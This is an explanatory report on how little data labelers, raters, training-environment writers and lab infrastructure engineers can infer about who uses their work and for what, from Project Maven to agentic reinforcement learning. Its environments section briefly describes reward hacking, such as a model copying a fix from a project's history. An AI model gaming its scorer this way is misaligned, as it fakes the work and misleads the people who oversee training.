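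## Image labelers for military AI who were not told the customer

People who label images for AI systems often work at home through a website and never learn which company the labels are for. In late 2017, some of them marked objects in overhead pictures for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage. Nobody told them that the customer was Google, or that Google was working for the military.

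### From the Pentagon to a worker's screen

The Defense Department started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first reported Google's role.

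Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, so its name was not on the Pentagon's contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team, who wrote that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. Black expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it first, but Google did not.

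To recognize buildings from above, the software had to learn from many pictures in which people had already marked them. In October 2017 Google sent raw images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, according to a later article in The Intercept. CrowdFlower, which soon renamed itself Figure Eight, ran a platform where people around the world signed up for small paid tasks. These workers told buildings, trees and other objects apart. Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month. Even a worker who learned that the customer was Google would still have been two contracts away from the Pentagon.

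The Intercept's article does not reproduce the instructions, but its interviews suggest that a worker saw an overhead picture and directions for labeling what was in it. A former worker on the platform said people usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines recognize a certain product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data. A Maven labeler therefore probably knew that she was teaching software to recognize things from above. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the labelers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous.

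Labelers could tell little about the customer from the pictures. A mapmaker or a city planner might want the same buildings marked, and Pleskow's company did similar labeling for driverless cars. Jones (2021) argues in *Work Without the Worker*, a book about this kind of labor, that drone video would probably have looked like innocuous footage of a city. Google told Gizmodo that the data were unclassified, which would explain how it could send them to people without security clearances. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, though The Intercept does not say where the Maven labelers lived.

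The workers The Intercept quoted described how the platform generally worked, and none claimed to have labeled Maven's images. Pleskow was in a good position to know what his company had told workers, but not what they had worked out for themselves, so a few may have guessed who the customer was without anyone recording it.

### How Google's employees found out

Some Google employees knew about the military customer from the start. In the same month that CrowdFlower received the images, fifty members of Google's Maven team met Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led the program. A week later, some of Google's cloud staff visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the software.

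Others learned about Maven when they were asked to build infrastructure for it. Laura Nolan, a software engineer in Dublin who led a team working on Google's cloud infrastructure, told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that a colleague informed her in late 2017 that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centers, which are physically cut off from other networks so they can hold classified information. She asked why Google needed something so complex and expensive, and he told her about Project Maven. Other employees she spoke to said it could not be happening. Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in the cloud division refused to build the air gap, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

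Most employees outside that division heard nothing until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Inside Google's Civil War* that they learned from an unsanctioned post on the company's internal social network. In *The Great Google Revolt*, a New York Times Magazine article, Scheiber and Conger (2020) credit the engineer Liz Fong-Jones with calling attention to the project in an internal blog post. Gizmodo's sources mentioned a mailing list instead. The news probably spread through several of these channels at once, and it reached the press within weeks.

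Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the project. They also wanted a clear policy on such work that would cover both Google and its contractors, according to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it in April, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. It had over 4,000 by June, or about 5 percent of full-time staff, and eventually nearly 5,000. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

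The employees who signed knew the customer and the product, but they disagreed with management about the purpose. Google said the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only." Critics feared that the military would use it to choose people to kill. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an analyst might use the same flagged image to protect a convoy or to plan a strike. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to the leaked emails, Google's share was $15 million over eighteen months, and the expected program budget was $250 million a year. Greene later wrote that she "did not always have accurate information."

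The labelers had much less information and no company meeting where they could ask questions. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no ethical complaints from them, but that is poor evidence that they approved. Maven had been in the news for months by then, but little of the coverage was about crowd workers, so a labeler who read about the protest had no particular reason to connect it with her own tasks.

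Google's employees have since lost some of this advantage. Beatrice Nolan reported in *Fortune* (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that Google had agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and about a thousand had signed by early May. An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said many colleagues still did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them. Laura Nolan, who had quit over Maven, said the company had responded to that protest by shutting down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network. A researcher who improves a general-purpose model also can't identify the customer from her own work, which would look the same without the military contract.

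### Appen and the US military

Appen, an Australian company that sells language and image data, acquired CrowdFlower in 2019, according to The Nation. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation of Appen's own military work. The Pulitzer Center's site carries the investigation as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026).

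The reporters had seen defense contracts worth $17 million that American military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Most of the projects concerned speech and language. Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500 together, supplied language data for a "tactical language interpreter." One mentioned the Rivet Joint, an American spy plane that intercepts communications. The reporters valued the Rivet Joint work at $145,000, less than 1 percent of the $17 million. They could not establish whether the Air Force used the data to process intercepted speech, test a new system or train the crew. When they filed freedom of information requests, one military unit sent back 720 pages that it had completely blacked out.

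The reporters also interviewed nine former Appen managers and several workers. One worker, whom they called Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a remote refugee camp in Kenya. Between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed Somali recordings for Appen, including news reports and public meetings. He and his friends asked one another what the work was for but could not work it out. He did not know who the customer was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. American forces were fighting in Somalia at the time, so he had a personal reason to want to know.

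Two of Appen's military contracts mentioned Somali. One was for a database of telephone conversations with transcriptions, and the other was for an Air Force research project on speech technology. No document links Ismail's recordings to either. The headline states that workers in Africa "have been helping" the military, but the text says only that they may have been, and that it is possible in Ismail's case.

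Some people almost certainly contributed to a military product, because somebody had to record and transcribe the Somali conversations that Appen sold. A former manager, whom the reporters called Will, ran teams of Somali gig workers and knew that he had worked on projects for military agencies. But the evidence does not show which workers contributed, where they lived or whether Ismail was one of them. Appen did not respond to the Bureau's questions.

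Later accounts were less cautious. Three days after the investigation, Kauffman (2026) wrote in *Done Data Work?* that it had revealed countless workers unknowingly working for the US military, and that they had contributed to systems used to watch Palestine and Venezuela. The Bureau had reported Rivet Joint flights near both places, but not that the planes had Appen's data on board.

Appen built a catalogue of speech and text datasets and sold them to various customers. If it sold the same recordings to a phone company one year and an air force the next, a worker who asked what they were for on the day of the task could have received an honest answer that later became incomplete.

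### Workers who suspected something

Krystal Kauffman, who wrote that article, had been a data worker herself. In 2015 she joined Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, because illness kept her at home. She had studied geology and was pleased when a customer named GeoHIVE offered work on satellite and aerial images. From late 2016 she marked nesting cranes, whales, solar panels, and tortoises in the Galápagos. A few years later the instructions asked her to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tire tracks in a sandy desert, and nobody told her which border.

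Kauffman completed a few sets, each with 10 to 15 pictures and paying between 25 and 65 cents, and then stopped. She kept feeling that someone would use the data to catch people, though she tried to believe it was for bringing them food and water. Only then did she and other workers look into GeoHIVE and find that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite imagery company with contracts from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. This made her suspicion more plausible but did not show who had ordered the desert task, and she concedes that she may have contributed to a "good" project.

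In *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’*, the sociologist Miceli (2024) recalls meeting Fatma, a 21-year-old refugee from Aleppo, in June 2019 at a labeling company in Sofia that had recruited her from a refugee camp. Fatma was working on satellite images, separating trees from bushes, and cars from people, roads and buildings. When Miceli asked whether the pictures could be of Syria, Fatma said the architecture and vehicles looked familiar. Then she whispered, "I hope this isn't for weapons."

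Fatma's manager said the company had a strong policy against warfare projects and that the customer made autopilots for air transport. The customer's website supported this but also listed drones among the uses of its technology, with surveillance as one application. Fatma may have been right about the place but wrong about the purpose, or right about both. She may also have expressed her worry only because of Miceli's question.

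Kauffman and Fatma both knew something relevant to the pictures. Kauffman could also compare the desert task with years of wildlife tasks from the same customer, and the instructions included the phrase "border crossings". Ismail knew the language and had lived through the conflict, but his recordings came in short, unrelated pieces. He might hear two minutes about someone in a market and then a stranger talking about security in the city. He also couldn't research the customer because he didn't have its name.

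Knowing the customer's name does not help much until a worker becomes suspicious. On Toloka, a platform owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, workers drew boxes around human bodies and uploaded photographs of their own faces. They could often see which company had requested a task, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024). Two of these companies, NTechLab and Tevian, supplied facial recognition software for Moscow's surveillance system. But five African workers told The Continent that they had not known what their work was for, and one said nobody had told them who the clients were. She may have done different tasks, or the company's name may have meant nothing to her. Kauffman had seen GeoHIVE's name for years before she felt the need to look it up.

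Workers also guess wrong. Jones quotes a team of sociologists who interviewed people labeling roads and tracks in photographs. Some thought the labels were for a video game, and others for a census of racetracks. The customer was developing driverless cars. Nobody knows how often such guesses are right, because people like Kauffman, who stop work and later write about it, are much easier to find than those who suspected something and continued, or who never wondered.

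### Why ordinary subcontracting has this effect

General Groves needed regulations, badges and a security staff to keep the Manhattan Project's workers from learning about one another's jobs. Labeling platforms produce much of the same ignorance through ordinary business practices. They divide work into small tasks because these are easy to price, check and assign to strangers. A worker who marks trees in one picture doesn't see the next picture or the software trained on both.

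Intermediaries then separate the worker from the customer. Jones gives the example of a person who believes she works for a site called YSense, which recruits for Appen, which hosts tasks for Google. Each company needs to know only its immediate customer and supplier. Large customers also use many suppliers. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026), the journalist Tatiana Dias describes research by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit, which identified at least 30 labeling suppliers serving five large technology companies. Amazon alone used 18. SOMO's researchers attribute this to bargaining over price, but it also limits how much each supplier knows about a customer's projects, an effect the Manhattan Project's managers sought deliberately when they split their orders for raw materials.

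Confidentiality terms limit what workers can learn from each other. Dias found that platforms often give projects nicknames, leave out the customer's name and require nondisclosure agreements. Appen tells workers in its terms not to discuss confidential information in outside groups. Platforms could use the same arrangement to supply people to rate a chatbot's answers.

Jones claims that Google used Figure Eight partly to keep Maven private, but he offers no direct evidence of that motive. Pleskow's remark that most customers stay anonymous suggests a simpler explanation. Google deliberately restricted publicity about its contract with ECS Federal, but it did not need a cover story for the labelers because anonymity was normal on the platform.

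Supervisors at the labeling companies may know little more than the labelers. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of such companies, describes a Bulgarian team that outlined vehicles in photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish customer. The man who chose the annotators, briefed them and answered their questions had no information about the planned product or its purpose. At Appen, Will understood the technical aims of his projects but not always why the customer wanted the data. He once felt that he was "part of a war somewhere" but could not get further answers. In the Manhattan Project, someone further up a supervisor's chain of command would have known the purpose, whereas at a labeling company the first person who knows may work for the customer, in another country.

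These compartments hide the customer from the workers better than they hide the tasks from outsiders. Poorly paid workers share tips in online groups and post instructional videos because working faster earns them more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) explains that its reporters discovered the Toloka tasks through these groups and videos, then used a quirk of the platform to see which company had ordered each one. They could then connect the boxes around human bodies to Moscow's cameras, a connection no worker could have made from a single task. Santosh, an Indian worker who had done tasks for NTechLab, was concerned to learn that they might have helped the authorities track political opponents.

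## What raters and writers of training environments can infer

Image labels teach a model to recognize things. To teach a model office work, AI laboratories such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, need realistic exercises and a way to score the results. Programming was the easiest place to start because a computer can check whether code works. Few other jobs allow such a clear test. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that the laboratories have collectively paid billions of dollars to professionals of all kinds to write down exactly what good work looks like.

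Most raters and writers of training environments work through staffing firms or specialized suppliers, not for the laboratory. The part of an exercise they produce largely determines what they can infer about the model.

### The market for exercises

Mercor, one of the largest staffing firms, said in early 2026 that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. By September its chief executive claimed a network of more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report. The figures are not directly comparable because a network includes people waiting for work.

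Smaller firms sell training environments. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a market survey from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of them in January. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some copy websites, such as food delivery services, for about $20,000 each. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. Copies of workplace software cost more. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, were told that a good replica of the messaging program Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000.

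The business has kept growing. Scale AI, an older data company, said in February that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved such environments, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The same report describes Halluminate, a nine-person startup that simulates financial work and says four of the five large American laboratories with closed models are paying customers. The founder of another supplier, Arcfront, said in November that its customers included four of the five leading laboratories, which he did not name, according to CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026). Both founders were promoting their companies, and nobody outside the companies seems to have checked the claims.

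Secrecy has commercial value in this market because a laboratory's orders show what it is trying to improve. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several other laboratories largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most, according to Kourabi and Patel. Two founders told Barber and Denain that customers pay four to five times more for exclusive environments. Some laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

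### What contractors learn about the client

Katya, a former journalist who spoke to Dzieza under a pseudonym, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote chatbot prompts, ideal replies and scoring checklists. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. As on the labeling platforms, projects have codenames, and workers who discover a customer's name are not allowed to share it, even with colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking the rules that they use a second codename in public discussions, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

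Workers can infer a good deal from a task even when a codename hides the customer. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage. Participants could guess that the customer was interested in surveillance video, but not who the customer was or what it would do with the recordings.

Contractors who train language models usually know more about their customer than the labelers on Project Maven did. One Mercor agreement lets workers describe their job as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab," so everyone who signs it knows that the work improves a model and roughly what kind of company is buying it. The managers above them may not know much more. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that the labs "want to keep us in the dark" about future orders, sometimes because they have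 not yet decided what they need.

Workers can also lose the chance to discuss their work with each other. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta, then invited them to do the same job for less pay under the name Nova. The new project's chat had only two channels and no private messages. At least one worker already knew that Meta was the customer, so Mercor probably limited the chat for reasons other than hiding this, but the limits still made it harder for workers to talk about the project.

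Other contractors know whose product they are improving. According to Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026), about 1,000 software engineers worked on a project that the data company Snorkel AI called "Marlin". They knew that it concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the work would have been difficult otherwise, because they had to invent situations in which a developer might use it. They did not know which versions of the model they were evaluating.

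*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. They too know the product, but the leaked material does not identify the model OpenAI is training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. The staffing firm Mercor also organizes this work, so it names the client on this project but hides it on another.

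Even a contractor who knows the product may not know how the data will be used. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI combines data from its different programs and feeds them back into an earlier stage of training, which improves its models broadly. If so, a contractor who is truthfully told that he is improving ChatGPT's manners may also be helping to train an agent.

### A choice between two answers

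A contractor on Project Lily reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several replies. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* gives the scale as one to seven. OpenAI wants less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. The contractor can therefore tell what sort of user the company has in mind and how it wants the chatbot to sound.

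Developers commonly use such ratings to train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer, then use its predictions as scores in reinforcement learning. The contractor does not see this happen. She may also see the reply without the work behind it. A model might have written two paragraphs about hotels from memory in a few seconds, or an agent might have searched forty websites first, and she would judge the paragraphs in the same way.

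The Marlin contractors also judged finished work. Each chose a software project from a list of thousands and asked for a change, such as a clearer way of storing certain records. The model returned two sets of code, and the contractor picked the better one. Contractors then sent follow-up requests to test whether the model kept track of the conversation. They could have learned from Anthropic's public descriptions that Claude Code can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Someone who compared the same code without knowing the product's name might have thought she was rating a simple code generator.

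Raters get some clues from the text they rate. In the first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood*, a rater who scored replies from one to five recalls that the replies seemed to date from an earlier period, when a chatbot would readily tell a user that he had autism. This was a reasonable guess about the model's age, but it does not explain why a company would want old replies rated. The company might have been testing the raters or comparing the old model with a new one.

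Not every rater pays close attention. One contractor told 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The same report mentions a document showing that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, but a large workforce does not guarantee that many of them could give a reliable account of the work.

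### A worked example with a checklist

Experts produce more detailed work, typically a request, an ideal answer (a "golden output") and a checklist of what a good answer must contain (a "rubric"). Some also write out every step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot, for a model to follow later.

For example, a lawyer might ask for a one-page summary of a lease. Her checklist could give 4 points for calculating the rent increase correctly, 3 for noticing that the tenant can leave after three years, 2 for inventing no clauses and 1 for staying within a page. A reply that misses only the tenant's right to leave scores 7 out of 10. A person or another language model can award these points, and Barber and Denain list a model grading this way as one kind of automatic scorer for reinforcement learning. Because the checklist looks the same for either use, the lawyer may think she is helping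 colleagues check quality when she is writing the scoring rule for thousands of rollouts.

A worker does learn which skill the customer wants, and often where the current model fails. Laboratories sometimes pay only for requests that their model cannot handle, called "stumpers". A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four checklists a week but by late 2025 could barely manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. His colleagues had the same difficulty, and the project ended. He had seen a model improve in his own field over many months, which few outsiders could have observed, but he could not tell whether his checklists had caused the improvement or the customer had switched to a newer model.

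Contractors may also learn only part of the purpose of their work. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarizes a report in Wired, OpenAI asked contractors for documents, spreadsheets and other work from their past or current jobs, paired with the original instructions. The reason given in an internal document was "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks." Outlook Business describes the aim as both training and evaluation. A contractor who relied on the internal document would have thought he was helping to build an evaluation. That may have been true of his files, but a laboratory can also train models on tasks written for evaluation.

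Larger projects divide the work on a single example among several groups. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers, consultants or bankers plays the staff of an imaginary company, such as a mining company deciding whether to open data centers, and produces a hundred or more documents. Another team then uses the documents to set problems for a model working in the simulated office. The first team does not have to know what the model will do with the documents, while the second can see that the model must navigate emails, calendars and files. Workers saw references to teams such as Management Consulting World No. 133 and suspected that hundreds or thousands of people were involved, but they could not count them.

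### An environment with tools and a scorer

An environment reveals more because its builders have to decide what the model can do, such as clicking buttons, running code or searching documents, and what each action does. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model makes a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the scorer compares the model's file with a correct one.

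Someone who writes such a task almost certainly knows that a model will take actions and roughly how many it will need. She also has to consider reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find the repaired version in the project's later history and copy it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered protection against reward hacking the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it took many rounds of checking. To prevent it well, a writer has to think in detail about what a model could do when nobody is watching each step.

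But other people who contribute to the same environment may know much less. Kourabi and Patel report that suppliers hire overseas developers to copy the pages of shopping or delivery sites. A developer who copies an order form might think it is for a demonstration or a software test. Doctors, lawyers and bankers may describe and grade the tasks without building any of the software. An engineer or manager integrates these parts, but only within one exercise.

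Many programming exercises have no human author. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 changes programmers had proposed to public software projects. A language model writes installation instructions, and automatic checks discard everything that does not work as a test, leaving 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 24,667 coding tasks from the public site GitHub to train one of its models. The programmers who made the original changes were fixing their own software and presumably had no idea that their work would become an exercise, so an investigator who tracked them down would find thousands of people with nothing relevant to report.

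### What buyers do with an environment

Laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning, for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate successful attempts, and for benchmarking, which only measures how well a finished model performs. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes one supplier's environments as both training and testing agents, so workers may not be able to infer from the maker's own description how an environment will be used.

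One employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by "perhaps 10-20x", which would make reinforcement learning 91 to 95 percent of the two combined. This was one person's rough impression of one firm's orders, and the ratio leaves out supervised training. Customers may also use environments for something other than what they requested them for. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how much his customers used his environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples to imitate, he thought this would be "pretty hard to answer."

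Writers of training environments can learn more from a customer's quality requirements than from the environment itself. Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, because otherwise the scores are all the same. Several interviewees therefore wanted the current model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 28 percent in a group of 16 rollouts, 73 percent in a group of 64, and 92 percent in a group of 128. Some buyers also want a mix of difficulties and discard a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

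Unlike a training environment, a benchmark can use a task that every current model fails, as long as a person has shown that it is possible. So if a manager rejects every task with a success rate of zero, the task writer has fairly good evidence that the customer intends to train a model. She might still be wrong, because a success rate of zero can also mean that the task is broken, and benchmark buyers don't want broken tasks either.

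Workers cannot infer the scale of the training from any of this. A supplier typically delivers a software package, which the buyer can copy and run on its own computers. The supplier's staff do the same work whether the buyer runs a hundred attempts or a hundred million. They also cannot see which other tasks the model practices, so they have little idea how broad its abilities will be.

### Three vendors and one buyer

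Suppose a laboratory orders environments from three firms that do not know about each other, with 300 tasks from each. One firm copies a spreadsheet program and writes tasks about budgets and sales, so its staff could easily think they are helping to build a bookkeeping tool. Another copies an industrial supplier's website and writes tasks such as finding the cheapest pump that can arrive by Friday, which would suit a narrow shopping assistant. The third packages small programs, each with a fault for the model to repair, which would suit a programming assistant.

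The laboratory could use these orders to train three separate models, each limited to its own product. It could also train one model on all 900 tasks, or connect the environments so that a single exercise needs all three. For example, the model might receive a message that a factory's pump has failed, look for a replacement in the browser and compare prices in the spreadsheet. When the factory's ordering program rejected the new part number, the model would repair the program and place the order. Kourabi and Patel describe combining a workplace chat program, a browser and a code editor in this way to create a more realistic software job.

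The three firms would deliver the same products whether the buyer used them for three tools or one agent. The buyer makes that choice after delivery, so the firms' employees would not have overlooked anything. If the employees met and broke their confidentiality agreements, they would learn that someone wanted each of these skills, but different codenames might keep them from realizing it was the same customer. Even if they knew that, they could not tell whether the customer was training one model or three. The buyer's researchers would know, because they choose which tasks go into a training run. A purchasing manager who saw all three invoices would know that the buyer had ordered all three products, but perhaps not what the combination was for.

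The technical specifications might connect the orders. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its suppliers in most fields to use particular sandbox frameworks, which are standard ways of running software in isolation. If all three firms in the example had to use the same one, their environments would be easier to combine. But a buyer with a dozen suppliers would want a common format anyway, so that its engineers didn't have to handle twelve.

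### What would change a careful worker's judgment

In 2026, workers often do not need to infer that agents are the goal, because suppliers advertise it. Turing built an imaginary pillow company, Cirrus Sleep, with salaries, performance reviews and office gossip so that agents could practice on it, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*. If a rule forbade training autonomous agents, a company that broke it would have to describe the same exercises differently. It could call them tests, or practice for a narrow tool. A worker would then have to look for facts that are better explained by the hidden training of an agent than by either of those descriptions.

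Task length is one of the more useful clues. An exercise that takes three clicks could belong to almost any product. One task in a test that Halluminate published in August requires a model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting minutes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. To do this, the model has to work through many steps and identify which instructions are out of date. The writer also knows whether the exercise includes a person who answers questions or approves changes, which is evidence of how much human direction the model will have. But a long task can still be narrow. A company might sell a tool that only revises contracts, with a lawyer who reads every draft before it goes out.

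Variety in the orders is better evidence that a customer's project is broad. If the spreadsheet firm also received orders for hospital records, court filings and warehouse software, a bookkeeping tool would no longer explain them all, but a worker would first have to find out whether they came from one customer. Even then, a large laboratory could be building several tools in separate departments, or testing a general model before deciding where it is safe to use.

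Secrecy about the user interface means much less. If the customer showed the spreadsheet firm a design in which a person accepts or rejects each change, the firm's staff would have some evidence that the product was a tool. If the customer refuses to show any design, they lack that evidence, but honest companies also hide unreleased products from competitors.

Suppose a worker in the spreadsheet firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the customer is secretly training a general agent. She also thinks 95 percent of such customers would hide the interface, but so would 90 percent of customers building a permitted tool. After the customer refuses to show it, her estimate should rise only to about 10.5 percent. Then she receives an order for very long exercises in which no person steps in. If she would expect that order from 60 percent of the secret agent builders but only 15 percent of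 the toolmakers, her estimate should rise to about 32 percent. That would justify asking questions, but she would still think an innocent explanation more likely.

Repeat orders can help a worker tell training from testing. Dzieza says that contractors produce a batch of data, the laboratory sees how it affects the model, and the work resumes with slightly different requirements. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. A worker who sees the same customer return for harder versions of an exercise soon after the model has mastered the old ones has reason to suspect a training cycle. However, the customer might also be replacing benchmarks that have become too easy, or improving a permitted tool.

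The absence of new orders is not reassuring, because laboratories keep copied websites and reuse them for later models. A growing workforce is ambiguous too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Victoria, a communications expert who worked on a leading laboratory's project under confidentiality terms, saw the number of contractors triple soon after she began. She concluded that the company was adding so many workers to the platform so that no task sat idle, which also fitted the shorter deadlines and the pay it withheld when people ran over them. She could also have taken the increase as a sign of a much larger training effort.

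## What infrastructure engineers inside an AI laboratory can see

A firm that sells a training environment normally can't see how the laboratory uses it after delivery. The laboratory's infrastructure engineers run the environment on machines they can inspect, so they have a better chance than the firm of telling whether it is being used for training or testing. How much they learn depends on which machines they look after.

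### The machinery of agentic RL

Agentic RL is reinforcement learning in which the model practices taking actions. Rollout servers hold a copy of the model and generate its next words. Sandboxes, which are isolated machines or parts of machines, carry out the actions it requests. A scorer grades each finished attempt, and a trainer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The system then copies the updated weights back to the rollout servers, so later attempts use them. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a technical report on training coding agents, describes this loop.

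The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one of the largest publicly documented systems of this kind, run by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. When the laboratory's model has to repair a faulty program, a control program starts a sandbox containing the code. The sandbox runs each command the model writes and returns the result, and automatic tests check the finished repair.

The sandboxes run on ordinary processors, separate from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run the model. The GPUs alternate between generating rollouts and training. Once enough rollouts have finished, the system pauses the rest, even mid-sentence, trains on the finished ones and loads the updated weights. The paused rollouts then continue where they left off, so one version of the model may begin a repair and a later version finish it.

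*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform in more detail. One unit of about 160 machines starts some 3 million sandboxes a day and has run more than 380,000 at once. Training V4.1 raised demand to millions of sandboxes at once across the platform. Other laboratories have reported smaller systems. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports up to 32,000 environments on roughly 400 machines. At Amazon, 122 training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, according to *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

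### 6.4 million actions, or none

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, with 64 rollouts per task and 100 actions per rollout. That makes 64,000 rollouts and 6.4 million actions. If the model takes ten seconds to write an action and receive the result, a rollout lasts about 17 minutes, close to the median lifetime of DeepSeek's most common type of sandbox. With 8,000 rollouts running at once, the sandboxes would receive about 800 actions per second, and the job would take a little over two hours.

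If the laboratory instead used 1,000 mathematics problems, there would again be 64,000 rollouts, but the model could write out its reasoning and final answer without using tools. A program would compare each answer with the correct one. The GPUs might be just as busy, but the sandboxes would have no actions to carry out.

An engineer can therefore infer from the number of actions how the model works, but not what subject it is learning, because mathematics can also involve tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an earlier model, describes tests of formal proofs that allowed up to 500 tool calls, including calls to a program that checks each proof. The programming job would not necessarily attract attention, because its 64,000 sandboxes would be about 2 percent of the number that one DeepSeek unit starts in a day.

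### What each team learns from routine work

The job scheduling team decides which jobs run on which GPUs. At DeepSeek, the scheduler can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, so its operators need to know each job's owner, size and priority. In most of the training runs that Yan and colleagues evaluated, eight GPUs did the training and eight generated rollouts. An operator who saw this split would have reason to suspect reinforcement learning, because serving users doesn't require a trainer. If the same GPUs do both, as at DeepSeek, the operator might see only one large job. The operator wouldn't have to open the tasks in either case.

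Network engineers see how much data moves, between which machines and how often. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main part, so at one byte per parameter, a copy would fill about 550 gigabytes. In *MintAct* (2026), a report on an agent that operates computer screens, the trainer sends new weights to the rollout servers at a fixed interval of training steps. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes sending them while attempts are still under way. A network engineer could recognize these large, regular transfers without reading the data. At DeepSeek, all messages between the GPU servers and the sandboxes pass through one gateway, so the engineers who maintain it can count the model's actions.

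Low-level performance engineers write the code that makes the GPUs calculate quickly, and much of this code is the same for a chatbot and an agent. These engineers can distinguish training from serving, because training includes a backward calculation that works out how to change each weight. They cannot tell from this calculation alone whether the model is learning from books or from its own attempts, but some assignments reveal this. DeepSeek's models send each piece of text through a few of their many internal subnetworks. When a model learns from its own attempts, the training software has to reuse the subnetworks that the model chose while generating the text. An engineer who writes the code for this must know that the model is learning from text it generated.

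The sandbox team sees what the model does. DeepSeek's monitoring software counts the running sandboxes for each user and task, and a single job can request as many as 32,000. The team also prepares their contents. In one week of early 2026, the platform served more than 150,000 different workspaces, which hold the code and other files for particular tasks. It also supports web browsers, Android phones and security exercises. The team can therefore see a wider variety of work than any single supplier of environments could, although it might not know which tasks went into which model.

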